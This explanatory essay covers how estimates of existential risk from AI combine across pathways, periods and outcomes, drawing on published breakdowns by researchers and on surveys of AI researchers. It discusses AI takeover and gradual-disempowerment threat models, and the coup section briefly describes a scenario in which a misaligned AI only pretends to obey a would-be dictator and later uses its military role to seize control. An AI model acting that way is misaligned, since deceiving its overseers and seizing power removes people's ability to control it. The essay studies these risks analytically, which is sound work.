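The probability that an accident comes first still overstates how much removing accident risk would reduce the total. Without accident risk, the total would be 1 − 0.70 × 0.60 = 58%, only 21 points lower than 79%, because in many of the cases where an accident is prevented, one of the other catastrophes would still happen.

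| Pathway | Probability if no other pathway existed | Probability of coming first | Fall in the total if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 50% | 35% | 21 points |
| Misuse | 30% | 18% | 9 points |
| Structural | 40% | 26% | 14 points |
| Sum | 120% | 79% | 44 points |

The gap is much narrower for the original, smaller inputs. There the three figures for accidents are 10%, 9.5% and 9.0 points.

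These differences affect how people should divide their efforts. Ord measures an existential risk's importance by its contribution to total risk. Under his "principle of proportionality", the world should spend on each risk in proportion to that contribution when the risks are equally tractable or nobody knows which is more tractable. *A critique of The Precipice* objects that he doesn't justify the principle and that its apparent source offers it only as a conjecture. The principle also needs a definition of "contribution", because the pessimist should spend 1.7, 1.9 or 2.3 times as much on accidents as on misuse, depending on the column used.

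*People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) works out how best to divide a fixed budget among several independent risks to maximise the product of the survival probabilities. In one example, humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another, so the chance of surviving both is 1.6%. Raising the 4% chance to 9% increases the chance of surviving both to 3.6% (0.09 × 0.40). Raising the 40% chance to 80% increases it only to 3.2% (0.04 × 0.80), although this looks like a far bigger improvement.

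In this model, the probability of surviving each risk rises linearly with spending, at a rate that differs between risks. The best plan is to spend first on the risk with the lowest ratio of survival probability to that rate. Spending raises this ratio until it equals the next risk's, and the budget is then split between the two so that their ratios stay equal. A risk can therefore deserve priority either because money reduces it cheaply or because humanity is unlikely to survive it.

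People find the second reason harder to act on. In the first experiment, 783 Americans divided an imaginary $100 million among three independent disasters, trying to minimise the chance that any would happen. They spread the money more evenly than was optimal. They correctly gave more to the risks that responded well to spending, but made too little allowance for low survival chances. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple rule with one weight for each consideration. The weight on survival chances was 0.97, compared with 3.63 for the optimal allocations, and the weight on responsiveness was 2.39, compared with 2.98. The bias persisted when the researchers reworded the task to emphasise survival, in a study with 2,072 participants overall.

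The participants were not experts, and the disasters were far more probable than most forecasters think the real ones are. When Elga described the work on an online forum, a commenter called Vasco pointed out that in one illustrative problem humanity had less than a 0.1% chance of surviving all three disasters. He argued that adding the reductions is a good approximation if every risk is at most about 10%. Elga mostly agreed. He calculated that a small improvement to a 90% survival chance is worth 10% more than the same improvement to a 99% chance, while the same improvement to an 80% chance is worth about 24% more than it is at 99%.

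For someone who puts accidents at 10% and misuse at 4%, the effect should rarely change a decision, because uncertainty about what the money would achieve is far larger. For the pessimist, cutting accident risk by one percentage point lowers the total by 0.42 points, and the same cut to misuse risk lowers it by 0.30. Elga's practical suggestion works for both. An adviser can present complete spending plans, with the overall risk that would remain under each, instead of presenting projects one by one with the risk each removes.

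### Different periods, conditions and outcomes

All these formulas require inputs that cover the same period. If a forecaster gives 10% for accidents by 2100 and 4% for misuse by 2050, 14% is not the total for either date. Converting one figure to the other's date requires an assumption about how the risk is spread over time. At a constant yearly rate, a 10% risk over 100 years is about 2.6% over any 25-year period. But a forecaster who expects the danger to peak soon after AGI arrives might put 7 of the 10 percentage points in a single 25-year period.

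Risk estimates for consecutive periods shouldn't simply be added either, because the estimate for the later period is usually conditional on humanity surviving the earlier one. If the risk is 5% up to 2050, and 10% from then until 2100 given survival to 2050, the total risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5%.

Adding estimates that assume different conditions causes similar errors. Suppose the 10% for accidents assumes AGI this century, which the forecaster considers 70% likely, and the 4% for misuse does not. The accident estimate then contributes 0.7 × 10% = 7%, so the sum for mutually exclusive pathways is 7% + 4% = 11%, not 14%.

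Sometimes two estimates rest on conditions that can't both hold. A forecaster might put the risk of takeover by misaligned AI at 20%, and give 10% for catastrophic misuse on the assumption that alignment succeeds and AI does what its users want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that better alignment may increase misuse, which makes it natural to estimate misuse this way. The 10% applies only to the 80% of worlds without a takeover, so it adds 8 percentage points. If misuse causes no catastrophe in the takeover worlds, the total is 28%.

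The estimates also have to be about the same outcome. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent human disempowerment, and note that these can overlap. If AI systems take permanent control in 2060 and the last humans die in 2080, both disempowerment and extinction have occurred. Adding the probabilities of the two outcomes counts this scenario twice.

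### From probabilities to expected losses

The arithmetic so far treats every existential catastrophe as equally severe. *Total existential risk*, a short reference article on Ord's concept, says that comparing risks by their contribution to the total assumes they differ only in probability, not severity, and that this assumption is typically warranted. But it is easy to doubt for pathways as different as extinction and a gradual loss of human influence.

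Suppose an accident catastrophe would destroy 90% of the future's value, because the AI systems that take over would preserve or create something of worth. Misuse would destroy 100%, through extinction. A structural catastrophe would leave a stable but badly organised world and destroy 30%. Keeping the first set of probabilities and treating the pathways as mutually exclusive, the expected losses are:

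| Pathway | Probability | Share of value lost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 10% | 90% | 9.0% |
| Misuse | 4% | 100% | 4.0% |
| Structural | 6% | 30% | 1.8% |
| Total | 20% | | 14.8% |

Structural risk is more probable than misuse but has less than half the expected loss. The combined expected loss also depends on how the pathways overlap. If they are independent, and each destroys its share of whatever value is left, the total is 1 − 0.91 × 0.96 × 0.982 = 14.2%.

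The 30% could stand for two different beliefs. The forecaster might think that a structural catastrophe would certainly leave the future 30% worse, or that it would have a 30% chance of permanently destroying all of the future's value and a 70% chance of ending in full recovery. The expected loss is 1.8% in both cases. But if "existential catastrophe" means the actual loss of at least half the future's value, the structural probability is zero under the first belief and 1.8% under the second. The two beliefs give the same result under the definition based on lost expected value, which Greaves also examines.

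Under a yes-or-no definition, the total risk depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 25%, all three pathways count and the total is 20%. With a threshold of 50% and the first belief about structural risk, the total drops to 14%, even though the forecast is the same. The expected loss is 14.8% in both cases.

A threshold also excludes losses that fall short of it. A 40% chance of losing 10% of the future's value has an expected loss of 4%, the same as the extinction pathway in the table, but it would not appear in any estimate of existential risk. A future full of suffering could also be worse than no future, so its loss would exceed 100%. If such a future were as bad as the hoped-for future is good, a 1% chance of it would have an expected loss of 2%, twice that of a 1% chance of extinction.

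### Outcomes that come in degrees

*Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that these in-between outcomes are too important to ignore. It argues against Maxipok, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle that people who want to do the most good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

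*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) tests the maxipok principle on an imaginary choice. Advanced bioweapons have created a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would reduce that risk to zero, but it would also limit moral and cultural diversity and entrench authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable at all later times. If a free future is worth 100, refusing has an expected value of 0.99 × 100 = 99, and accepting has an expected value of 95. Under maxipok, the right choice is still to accept, because only the probability of catastrophe counts.

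The paper separates the two effects with a formula in which *P* is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript *x* marks an action, and *b* marks a baseline in which the decision-maker does nothing useful.

change in expected value = (*P*ₓ − *P*_b) × *K*_b + *P*ₓ × (*K*ₓ − *K*_b)

The first term is the action's "existential impact" and the second its "trajectory impact". For the world government, the existential impact is 0.01 × 100 = +1 and the trajectory impact is 1.00 × (95 − 100) = −5, for a net change of −4. Even an accurate estimate of existential risk is informative only about *P*.

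Looking only at *P* would be reasonable if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to some very high value. The paper calls this view Dichotomy. Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk becomes less useful if there are many plausible scenarios whose quality varies continuously. He also suggested that many civilisations that are good enough may gradually approach the best possible course, which would be a reason to expect Dichotomy.

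*Beyond Existential Risk* replies that an immortal dictator might learn what is morally best and not care, or might avoid learning it. It considers two further defences. The first is that value has an upper limit, so any reasonably good future comes close to the maximum. The paper objects that badness seems to have no such limit, which leaves a wide range of bad futures to improve. The second is that the best use of resources is so much better than any other that only near-perfect futures have much value. But different groups might divide space among themselves and use their shares differently, in which case the future could have any fraction of the possible value.

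The paper also argues from uncertainty. Someone unsure whether the future is all-or-nothing should average over both possibilities, and the average usually gives some probability to outcomes between the extremes. The paper acknowledges that this argument is too quick, since all-or-nothing views could still dominate the average if their best futures were far more valuable than those of other views.

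The argument also requires smaller changes to last. If the world government fell after a thousand years and left no trace, the 5% loss would apply to a tiny part of a very long future, and preventing extinction would again be the better choice. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that AGI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because digital systems can copy themselves exactly and check the copies for changes. It judges permanent entrenchment of some kind this century to be at least as likely as extinction. The argument depends most on this judgment, which the paper supports with plausible mechanisms but not with evidence that such arrangements endure.

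*The basic case for better futures* (MacAskill and Trammell, 2025) approximates the expected value of the future as the product of "Surviving", the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and "Flourishing", the expected value of the future given survival. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) illustrates this with an 80% chance of surviving and a future that is then only 10% as good as the best feasible one, figures close to MacAskill's own views. Making survival certain would add 0.20 × 10% = 2% of the best feasible value. Making the future as good as possible, without changing the chance of survival, would add 0.80 × 90% = 72%, or 36 times as much.

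The factor of 36 depends heavily on the 10%. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, MacAskill and finm (2025) compare reaching a near-best future to sailing for an uninhabited island, which is harder if the island is small and navigation is poor. Someone who thinks the island is large might expect a surviving civilisation to achieve 90% of what is feasible. Certain survival would then add 18% and perfect flourishing only 8%, so survival would matter more. MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his position is that improving the future may be less tractable than preventing catastrophe, and he claims only that the two kinds of work are of comparable priority.

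His calculation also raises the question of which baseline to measure an expected loss against. The 14.8% in the table above is a share of the value the forecaster expects the future to have if none of the listed catastrophes happens. If that future is only 10% as good as the best feasible one, the same loss is about 1.5% of the best feasible value. The ranking of the pathways stays the same, but their combined loss is small compared with the 90% of the best feasible value that would be missing even without a catastrophe.

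MacAskill adds that the worlds in which someone prevents a catastrophe may not be typical. A world that needs saving is more likely to be badly coordinated or otherwise vulnerable, so its future is probably worse than average. If those worlds have futures only 60% as valuable as the forecaster's ordinary one, preventing every accident catastrophe in the table would gain 5.4% of the ordinary future's value instead of 9%. The probability of an accident and the share of value it destroys would be unchanged.

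## Breakdowns published by individual researchers

People who publish estimates of existential risk from AI often give only a total. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, collects such totals in its *List of p(doom) values*. A few researchers have divided their totals into parts, which shows more clearly what they expect to go wrong.

### Christiano's 46%

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who then ran the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, published his figures in 2023 because people often asked him how likely AI was to end badly. He answered several versions of the question. The broadest was whether humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, meaning AI that makes human labour obsolete. He put this at 46%, in three parts:

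- 22% for AI takeover, made up of 15% for systems that humans build and 7% for smarter systems that those AIs later build
- 9% for additional extinction risk, for example from more destructive war or terrorism
- 15% for other irreversible mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments or people "driving ourselves crazy"

Christiano's figures add up exactly because he defined each one to exclude those before it. The 9% covers only deaths without a takeover, and the 15% covers only futures that go wrong in some other way.

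He also gave a 20% probability that most humans die within the same ten years. This consists of 11% for deaths caused by a takeover, which the 22% already includes, and the same 9% for deaths from other causes. Adding 22%, 20% and 15% gives 57%, which counts the 11 points twice. The probability of a takeover or mass death is 22 + 20 − 11 = 31%, and the 15% for other mistakes brings the total to 46%.

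Christiano's figures imply that about half of AI takeovers would kill most people. He told a reader that human survival would depend mainly on AI systems caring a little about humans, which he found plausible.

Christiano's definitions are less precise than his figures. He first gave 9% as the probability that more than half of humanity dies, then reused it as a probability of extinction. He later acknowledged that he had assumed the two were very similar. If humanity recovered from a third of those disasters, his total would fall to 43%. His 7% for later takeovers had no deadline, although the total covers ten years. When a reader asked about this, he said that almost all of the takeover risk fell within the ten years, but that his views weren't precise enough to separate the two.

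### Fitting the parts into three categories

Christiano did not use the categories of accident, misuse and structural risk, and his parts fit them only approximately.

| Christiano's part | Probability | Closest category | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by AI that humans build | 15% | Accident | A race or a deliberate human act may also be a necessary cause |
| Takeover by AI that other AI builds | 7% | Accident | Competition may have led people to hand over control |
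| Extinction without takeover | 9% | Misuse | A war may have mainly structural causes |
| Other irreversible mistakes | 15% | Structural | A dictator may create a dystopia on purpose |

Accidents account for 15 or 22 percentage points, misuse for 0 to 24, and structural risk for 0 to 31, depending on how a reader assigns the doubtful cases. Only the 15% for takeover by human-built AI fits fairly clearly under one pathway, accidents, and even that depends on classifying a catastrophe by its nearest cause.

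It is also unclear how much of the 46% is risk from AI. Christiano thought AI might speed up technological change so much that something else would kill people soon afterwards. He wouldn't call those deaths "from AI", though he doubted the distinction would comfort most people. His 9% combines those deaths with ones that AI causes more directly. Depending on what counts, his p(doom) could be 22%, 46% or something in between. One commenter had thought his figure was closer to 20% than to 50%, and a list that circulated earlier in 2023 gave it as 10–20%.

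### Christiano's caveats and conditions

Christiano described his figures as best guesses and did not claim to have derived them from a calibrated model. Only the 15% for takeover by human-built AI was really related to his work. The other two-thirds or so of the 46% falls outside his expertise, and he had thought about those questions only "a bit in passing". He advised readers not to defer to him on the 15%, and even less on the rest.

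His answers also varied from day to day, usually without new evidence. He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. He asked readers to treat the figures as having "0.5 significant figures", meaning that even the first digit is unreliable. The fact that the parts add up to exactly 46% therefore shows only that they don't overlap.

His estimates account for the efforts he expected people to make to prevent a catastrophe. If people made no effort to avoid takeover, he would raise the 15% to about 50%. If nobody ever made such an effort and nothing else went wrong, he thought the chance of an eventual takeover might be 80–90%. But he doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent assumption, because it is hard to separate policy from the ordinary care a company takes to make a good product.

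Another commenter gave at least 95%, but on the condition that whatever people tried was insufficient. That condition already assumes much of the failure, so the two figures measure different things. Christiano still thought they disagreed on substance. He had very little idea how hard takeover would be to prevent, and no argument had persuaded him that takeover was a strong default.

### Ngo's unassigned third

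Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied under Christiano's post with a rough breakdown. He gave misuse a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, mainly because AI would be very good at making weapons, although he found no particular argument for this risk strong. He also gave a 60% chance that people would solve alignment before AI took over the world.

Finally, he set aside 33% for "Knightian uncertainty", a term for uncertainty that people can't put into probabilities with any confidence. In his usage, it meant a one-in-three chance that events would not fit any of his categories very well. The reply did not show all the working, but these steps reproduce his results:

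- misuse: 0.67 × 0.10 = 7%
- takeover: 0.67 × 0.90 × 0.40 = 24%
- a good outcome: 0.67 × 0.90 × 0.60 = 36%
- unassigned: 33%

Takeover and misuse add up to a 31% chance of doom. That looks much more optimistic than Christiano's 46%, but most of the difference comes from the unassigned third. Without it, Ngo's total is also 46%:

| | Christiano | Ngo, as stated | Ngo, if his categories apply |
|---|---|---|---|
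| Takeover | 22% | 24% | 36% |
| Misuse, or extinction without takeover | 9% | 7% | 10% |
| Other irreversible mistakes | 15% | No figure | No figure |
| Total catastrophe | 46% | 31% | 46% |
| No such catastrophe | 54% | 36% | 54% |
| Unassigned | None | 33% | None |

Ngo and Christiano gave equal totals but disagreed about pathways. Ngo thought the world was robust and would take active effort to derail, so he was more sceptical than Christiano of catastrophes without a takeover. Someone choosing between work on alignment and work on social stability would learn more from the table's rows than from its totals.

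Including the unassigned third in a sum also requires an assumption about how likely those futures are to be catastrophic. Ngo's total would be 64% if all of them were catastrophic and 31% if none were. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, Ngo recommends that people who state a probability mention that it would change under a different view of Knightian uncertainty. Listeners could then tell whether two people disagree about AI or only about how much probability to leave unassigned.

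### Garfinkel's total without parts

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a much lower estimate in 2020, putting the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe in the next century at 0.1–1%. He had discussed the case for work on AI risk in an interview with 80,000 Hours (2020), a careers advice organisation, and took readers' questions in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*. He no longer found the central argument of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* very compelling, but still considered AI safety a high priority.

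A reader who kept a database of existential risk estimates asked what Garfinkel's range covered. It might mostly reflect the classic scenario of a superintelligent system with the wrong goals, the slower failures that Christiano had described, or deliberate misuse. Garfinkel might also find every specific scenario very unlikely and still suspect that something as important as AGI could go badly wrong. The range is compatible with all of these views. It limits each pathway to at most 1%, but doesn't show which one to work on.

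Garfinkel also explained why he would probably give low figures for other human-made risks. It seems very hard to kill nearly everyone, and complex societies recovered from the Bronze Age collapse and the fall of Rome within a couple of thousand years. The same reasons would lower an estimate for AI-assisted pandemics or wars, but they matter much less for a takeover, where many people might survive without regaining control.

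The figures from Christiano, Ngo and Garfinkel predate the capable AI agents of 2025 and 2026, and the three researchers may have changed their minds since.

### Gradual disempowerment

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who formerly led a team at Anthropic, gave one of the higher recent estimates. He co-wrote a paper on gradual disempowerment, a pathway in which people lose control of society even if every AI does what its operator asks.

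In his account, Western states have treated their citizens well for the last few centuries because they needed them as workers and soldiers. Once AI does both jobs more cheaply, governments lose that reason to protect people's freedom. Large numbers of unemployed people would also have time to protest, and governments under competitive pressure might suppress those protests.

Living standards could still rise for a long time. The danger comes later, when the machine economy has grown so large that people have to compete with it for scarce land or energy. People might legally own the machines, but Duvenaud doubts that those running the economy would respect that ownership forever. He admits that he has no decisive argument for this and that humans might keep a small share of the wealth indefinitely.

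In an interview recorded in August 2025 and released in January 2026, Rob Wiblin asked David Duvenaud to divide his probability of doom between gradual disempowerment and a more sudden loss of control. Duvenaud gave only a total, 70–80% by 2100. In the future he considers most likely, humanity goes some way towards gradual disempowerment, and then alignment fails or a much faster takeover happens. That scenario would be hard to assign to a single pathway, because the immediate cause of the catastrophe is an accident but a structural process may have made it possible.

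His estimate also depends heavily on his values. By "doom" he means a world that has lost almost everything he values, even if some people survive in some form. This includes a future in which competition replaces humanity with "relatively interesting" successors. If he thought that future was just as likely but good, his estimate would fall by at least 60 percentage points, to 5–10%, and his remaining worry would be a permanent world power with mostly the wrong values.

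*Varieties of Doom* describes a similar problem. Its author used to give a p(doom) of 12% in private, but stopped offering a figure in public because "doom" covered seven outcomes, from a loss of purpose to extermination by machines. These outcomes are entangled, so a person who stops believing in one may transfer the worry to another. The author would value a future in which humanlike AI kills humanity and then settles the universe at perhaps 70% of the best possible future, so a 10% chance of it would mean an expected loss of 3% of the best future's value, compared with 10% if the AI created nothing of value.

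### AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson studies how a small group could use AI to seize a country. In one scenario, people inside a company give its AI systems secret loyalties. The Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025) also covers this scenario. Company leaders might proceed gradually, first withholding news of a new capability and then adjusting the rules for the AI's behaviour so that it ultimately obeys them.

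In an April 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson declined to estimate the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, because "any numbers would be made up". He said only that he wasn't confident enough to put it below 1%. His interviewer thought it was a fair bit higher. Davidson still considers a coup unlikely, because power is widely distributed today and almost everyone who holds some has a reason to demand AI without hidden loyalties.

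His 1% would be hard to combine with an estimate of takeover risk. In one of his scenarios, a would-be dictator trains an AI to be secretly loyal, but the AI is misaligned and only pretends to obey. The dictator seizes power and gives the AI a role in the armed forces, and the AI later uses that role to take control itself. The coup and the AI takeover are then two stages of one catastrophe. A dictatorship in one country might also fall short of an existential catastrophe.

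### Misaligned takeover and other recent estimates

Recent estimates of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI vary widely. On a 2026 podcast hosted by Shapira, Harlan Stewart gave a 60–90% overall chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone. He distinguished this from the risk if someone built such a system tomorrow with current methods. He gave a range to convey that he was "not measuring something". In a 2025 summary of his view, MacAskill described takeover risk as high but not extremely high, with 1–40% as an example.

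A reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also writing in 2025, multiplied the probabilities of several steps to estimate a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. He gave a higher chance, about 8%, to people using AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in some other way.

| Person | Date | Outcome | Estimate | Period | Conditions |
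|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 2023 | Irreversible damage to humanity's future | 46% | Within 10 years of powerful AI | Expected prevention efforts |
| Ngo | 2023 | Takeover or catastrophic misuse | 31%, with 33% unassigned | None stated | None stated |
| Garfinkel | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 0.1–1% | Next century | None stated |
| Duvenaud | 2025 | Loss of almost everything he values | 70–80% | By 2100 | Replacement by AI counts as doom |
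| Davidson | 2025 | Small group seizes the United States | No figure; would not say under 1% | None stated | None stated |
| Stewart | 2026 | Superintelligent AI kills everyone | 60–90% | None stated | Overall, not "if built tomorrow" |
| MacAskill | 2025 | Existential catastrophe by AI takeover | 1–40% | None stated | None stated |
| Book reviewer | 2025 | Misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone | 2.6% | None stated | Includes a 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligent agents |
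| Book reviewer | 2025 | AI used in other ways for extinction or disempowerment | About 8% | "Near future" | None stated |

None of these people gives a separate figure for an AI-assisted pandemic. Christiano's 9%, Ngo's misuse estimate and the reviewer's 8% presumably all cover such a pandemic, along with other kinds of violence.

Of the estimates in the table, only the reviewer's two could reasonably be added. He describes them as separate routes, so his total is roughly 11% if both cover about the same period. Adding different people's estimates makes less sense. Stewart's estimate for misaligned AI overlaps with Duvenaud's total, which includes sudden takeovers. Even without an overlap, adding Stewart's takeover estimate to the reviewer's 8% for misuse would produce a total that neither of them believes. Averaging has similar problems when outcomes and periods differ as much as they do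 here.

### Checking one person's figures

A breakdown lets readers check whether a person's beliefs fit together. According to a later comment under Christiano's post, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, put his p(doom) at about 12% and the probability of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. If he meant extinction caused by AI, extinction by 2050 makes up at least three-quarters of his p(doom), a share the commenter thought was far too high. Christiano's corresponding share is at most 43% (20 ÷ 46), even assuming that every disaster that kills most people leads to extinction and happens by 2050. Both sets of numbers are coherent, but Buterin might want to change one of his after seeing what they imply together.

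Consistency is no evidence that these probabilities are accurate. There are no past cases to check them against, and even the eventual outcome would be little evidence of who was right. A catastrophe would favour a forecast of 46% over one of 31% by only about 1.5 to 1, and a good outcome would favour the lower forecast by about 1.3 to 1.

Agreement between forecasters is weak evidence that their estimates are right, particularly if one of them has just read the other's. Ngo noticed that many of his numbers were close to Christiano's and guessed that this mostly showed how uninformative explicit probabilities are in this field.

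A precise figure can also start as a rough guess. Carl Feynman, who gave his p(doom) as 43%, had started at 50% "based on feels" and moved it by a few points every few weeks as the news made him more or less worried. At one point it was in the 70s. He considers the adjustments easier to defend than the starting number.

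## Surveys that ask for the total or for the parts

Christiano, Ngo and the others who published estimates all chose to write about the subject. Surveys also include people who might never have published an estimate, and they ask everyone the same questions. Some surveys ask for the total risk from AI, while others ask how it divides into parts.

### Five scenarios and "other"

An early survey about the parts took place in August 2020. The organisers contacted 135 researchers, most of them at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then say how likely it was that each of these scenarios was the one that had happened:

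- **Superintelligence:** a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- **Influence-seeking:** training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence, and they fail catastrophically once they are capable enough.
- **Easy-to-measure goals:** AI systems pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future.
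- **War:** developments in AI worsen a war between humans, which causes a catastrophe that would not have happened without them.
- **Misuse:** one or more actors intentionally use AI in a way that causes the catastrophe.

A last option, "other scenarios", covered everything else. The definitions also prevented some double counting, because the third scenario excluded any future in which one of the first two occurred, and misuse excluded wars that would not have happened without AI.

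The medians for the five named scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Although the named scenarios had similar medians, most researchers did not spread their answers evenly. Of the respondents, 89% gave at least two scenarios 10% or less, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more.

Respondents weren't confident in these answers either. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (the certainty people have about a fair die). The high figure for "other scenarios" also suggests uncertainty. Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind, and most of those had no public write-up. A forecaster who adds up only the familiar pathways would leave them out.

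The five scenarios only roughly match the three categories. Classified by nearest cause, the first three are accidents and the last two are misuse. War counts as misuse because the organisers defined that scenario as one in which deliberate human actions, such as the use of nuclear weapons, directly cause the catastrophe. War and the pursuit of easy-to-measure goals could both be structural if classified by main driver instead.

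### Why the medians do not add up

The options covered every possibility, so each respondent's six figures should add up to 100%. The six medians add up to only 70–82.5%. This doesn't mean that respondents made a mistake or left something out. Medians of parts need not add up to the median of the whole, as an invented example with three respondents shows:

| Respondent | Superintelligence | Influence-seeking | Easy-to-measure goals | All three together | Everything else |
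|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 5% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 5% | 40% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| C | 5% | 5% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| Mean | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 50% | 50% |

All three respondents give misaligned AI a 50% share of the risk, but they disagree about which kind. For each scenario, one respondent gives a high share and two give low ones, so the median is a low share. The three medians add up to 15%.

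Similarly, in the real survey, the medians for the three misalignment scenarios add up to 30–37.5%. When the organisers added up each respondent's three figures before taking the median, they got 50%. A reader with only the separate medians would conclude that these researchers attributed about a third of the risk to misaligned AI, when the typical respondent attributed half of it.

Means add up whenever each respondent's answers do. In the 2020 survey, the means were 15–18% for each named scenario and 25% for the rest. A few extreme answers can move a mean a long way, so survey reports often prefer medians. For a breakdown, the simplest solution is to add up each respondent's figures before summarising across respondents.

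The averages may also look even because respondents with no opinion divided their probability equally among the six options. That would give each option 16.7%, which is close to the means for the named scenarios. Three of the options were about misalignment, so an equal split would also give misalignment 50%, exactly the median. The wide spread of answers shows that many respondents did have opinions, but the organisers' decision to describe three kinds of misalignment and only one kind of misuse may still have influenced the result.

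These shares are also conditional on a catastrophe, so they don't give the probability of any pathway. Multiplying them by a total from another survey can produce a large error. Suppose one researcher puts the total risk at 40% and attributes a tenth of it to misuse, while another puts the total at 2% and attributes half of it to misuse. Their probabilities of a misuse catastrophe are 4% and 1%, for an average of 2.5%. Multiplying their average total (21%) by their average share (30%) gives 6.3%, which is too high because the researcher with the higher total attributes a smaller share of it to misuse.

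The survey is also six years old. By 2020, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field, so views about the parts can change within a few years. The organisers suggested that respondents might have begun to expect some other catastrophe first.

### One question in three versions

The largest survey about the total had a very different sample. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected predictions from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). Most of them work on AI itself and not on its risks. Grace and colleagues warn that they may lack general forecasting skills, or knowledge of the non-technical factors that influence how AI develops.

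The team gave different versions of many questions to random groups of respondents to measure the effect of wording. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, explains in its *FAQ* that one question about extinction had three versions. The general version asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another asked for the probability that human inability to control future advanced AI systems will cause this outcome. The third repeated the general question but limited it to the next 100 years.

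*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which compares a later audience with these researchers, reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 answers to the general version. The control version reportedly had a median of 10%.

This is the wrong way round, because if people's inability to control AI causes human extinction, then AI advances have caused it. Anyone who gives the first event 10% should therefore give the second at least 10%, and more if they think misuse or war could also cause extinction. Nobody had to answer both versions, so no individual contradicted themselves. But respondents were assigned to groups at random, so the groups should have held about the same beliefs. If everyone had answered coherently, the median for the control version could have been higher than the general one only by chance. The 100-year version is also narrower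 than the general one, so a higher median there would be just as puzzling.

The difference in opinion may be smaller than a doubling suggests. Grace and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. A median of 10% requires at least half of respondents to answer 10% or more, so the share who did so under that wording was at most about one percentage point above half. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and if two in every hundred respondents had written 5% instead of 10%, the median would probably have dropped to 5% or close to it.

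Wording could still explain part of the gap. "Human inability to control" AI gives respondents a mechanism to imagine, whereas they have to think of one themselves when answering the general question. Some respondents may also have assumed this inability and estimated how likely extinction would then be. That conditional probability can be higher than their answer to the general question without any inconsistency. The medians alone can't show which explanation is right.

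The same survey contains a much larger inconsistency about timelines. One group predicted when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and another predicted when they would be able to do so for every *occupation*. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second milestone should come no later than the first, or at most shortly after. But the forecasts gave a 50% chance of reaching the first by 2047 and the second only by 2116. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than 60 years.

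Grace and colleagues don't know the reason. They point out that before respondents predicted the automation of all occupations, they had considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles. Also, only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

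Answers also depended on whether the question asked for a year or a probability. Some respondents gave the year by which they thought a milestone had a 50% chance of being reached, and others gave probabilities for fixed years. For the automation of all tasks, the first method put the 50% point 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. The question format could also change an estimate of existential risk by 2100, because that estimate depends partly on when people expect advanced AI to arrive.

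### Different respondents, different totals

Respondents also disagreed a lot, which the median of 5% doesn't show. Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from AI that outperforms humans at every task were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 59% of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

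Other groups give much higher totals. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports how an audience at Harvard University answered an adapted version of the general question before an event on the subject. The median was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a meeting for leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety put the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at a median of 25% and a mean of 34%.

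The surveys polled different groups, so their figures don't establish a trend from 5% in 2023 to 25% or 50% later. People who come to a talk on existential risk are probably more worried than average, and people who doubt that the risk is serious rarely become leaders in AI safety. The Harvard question also included a remark about "unimpeded" AI development and offered ranges instead of a blank space. Some of the difference may reflect a real change of opinion, since capabilities advanced a great deal between the surveys, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

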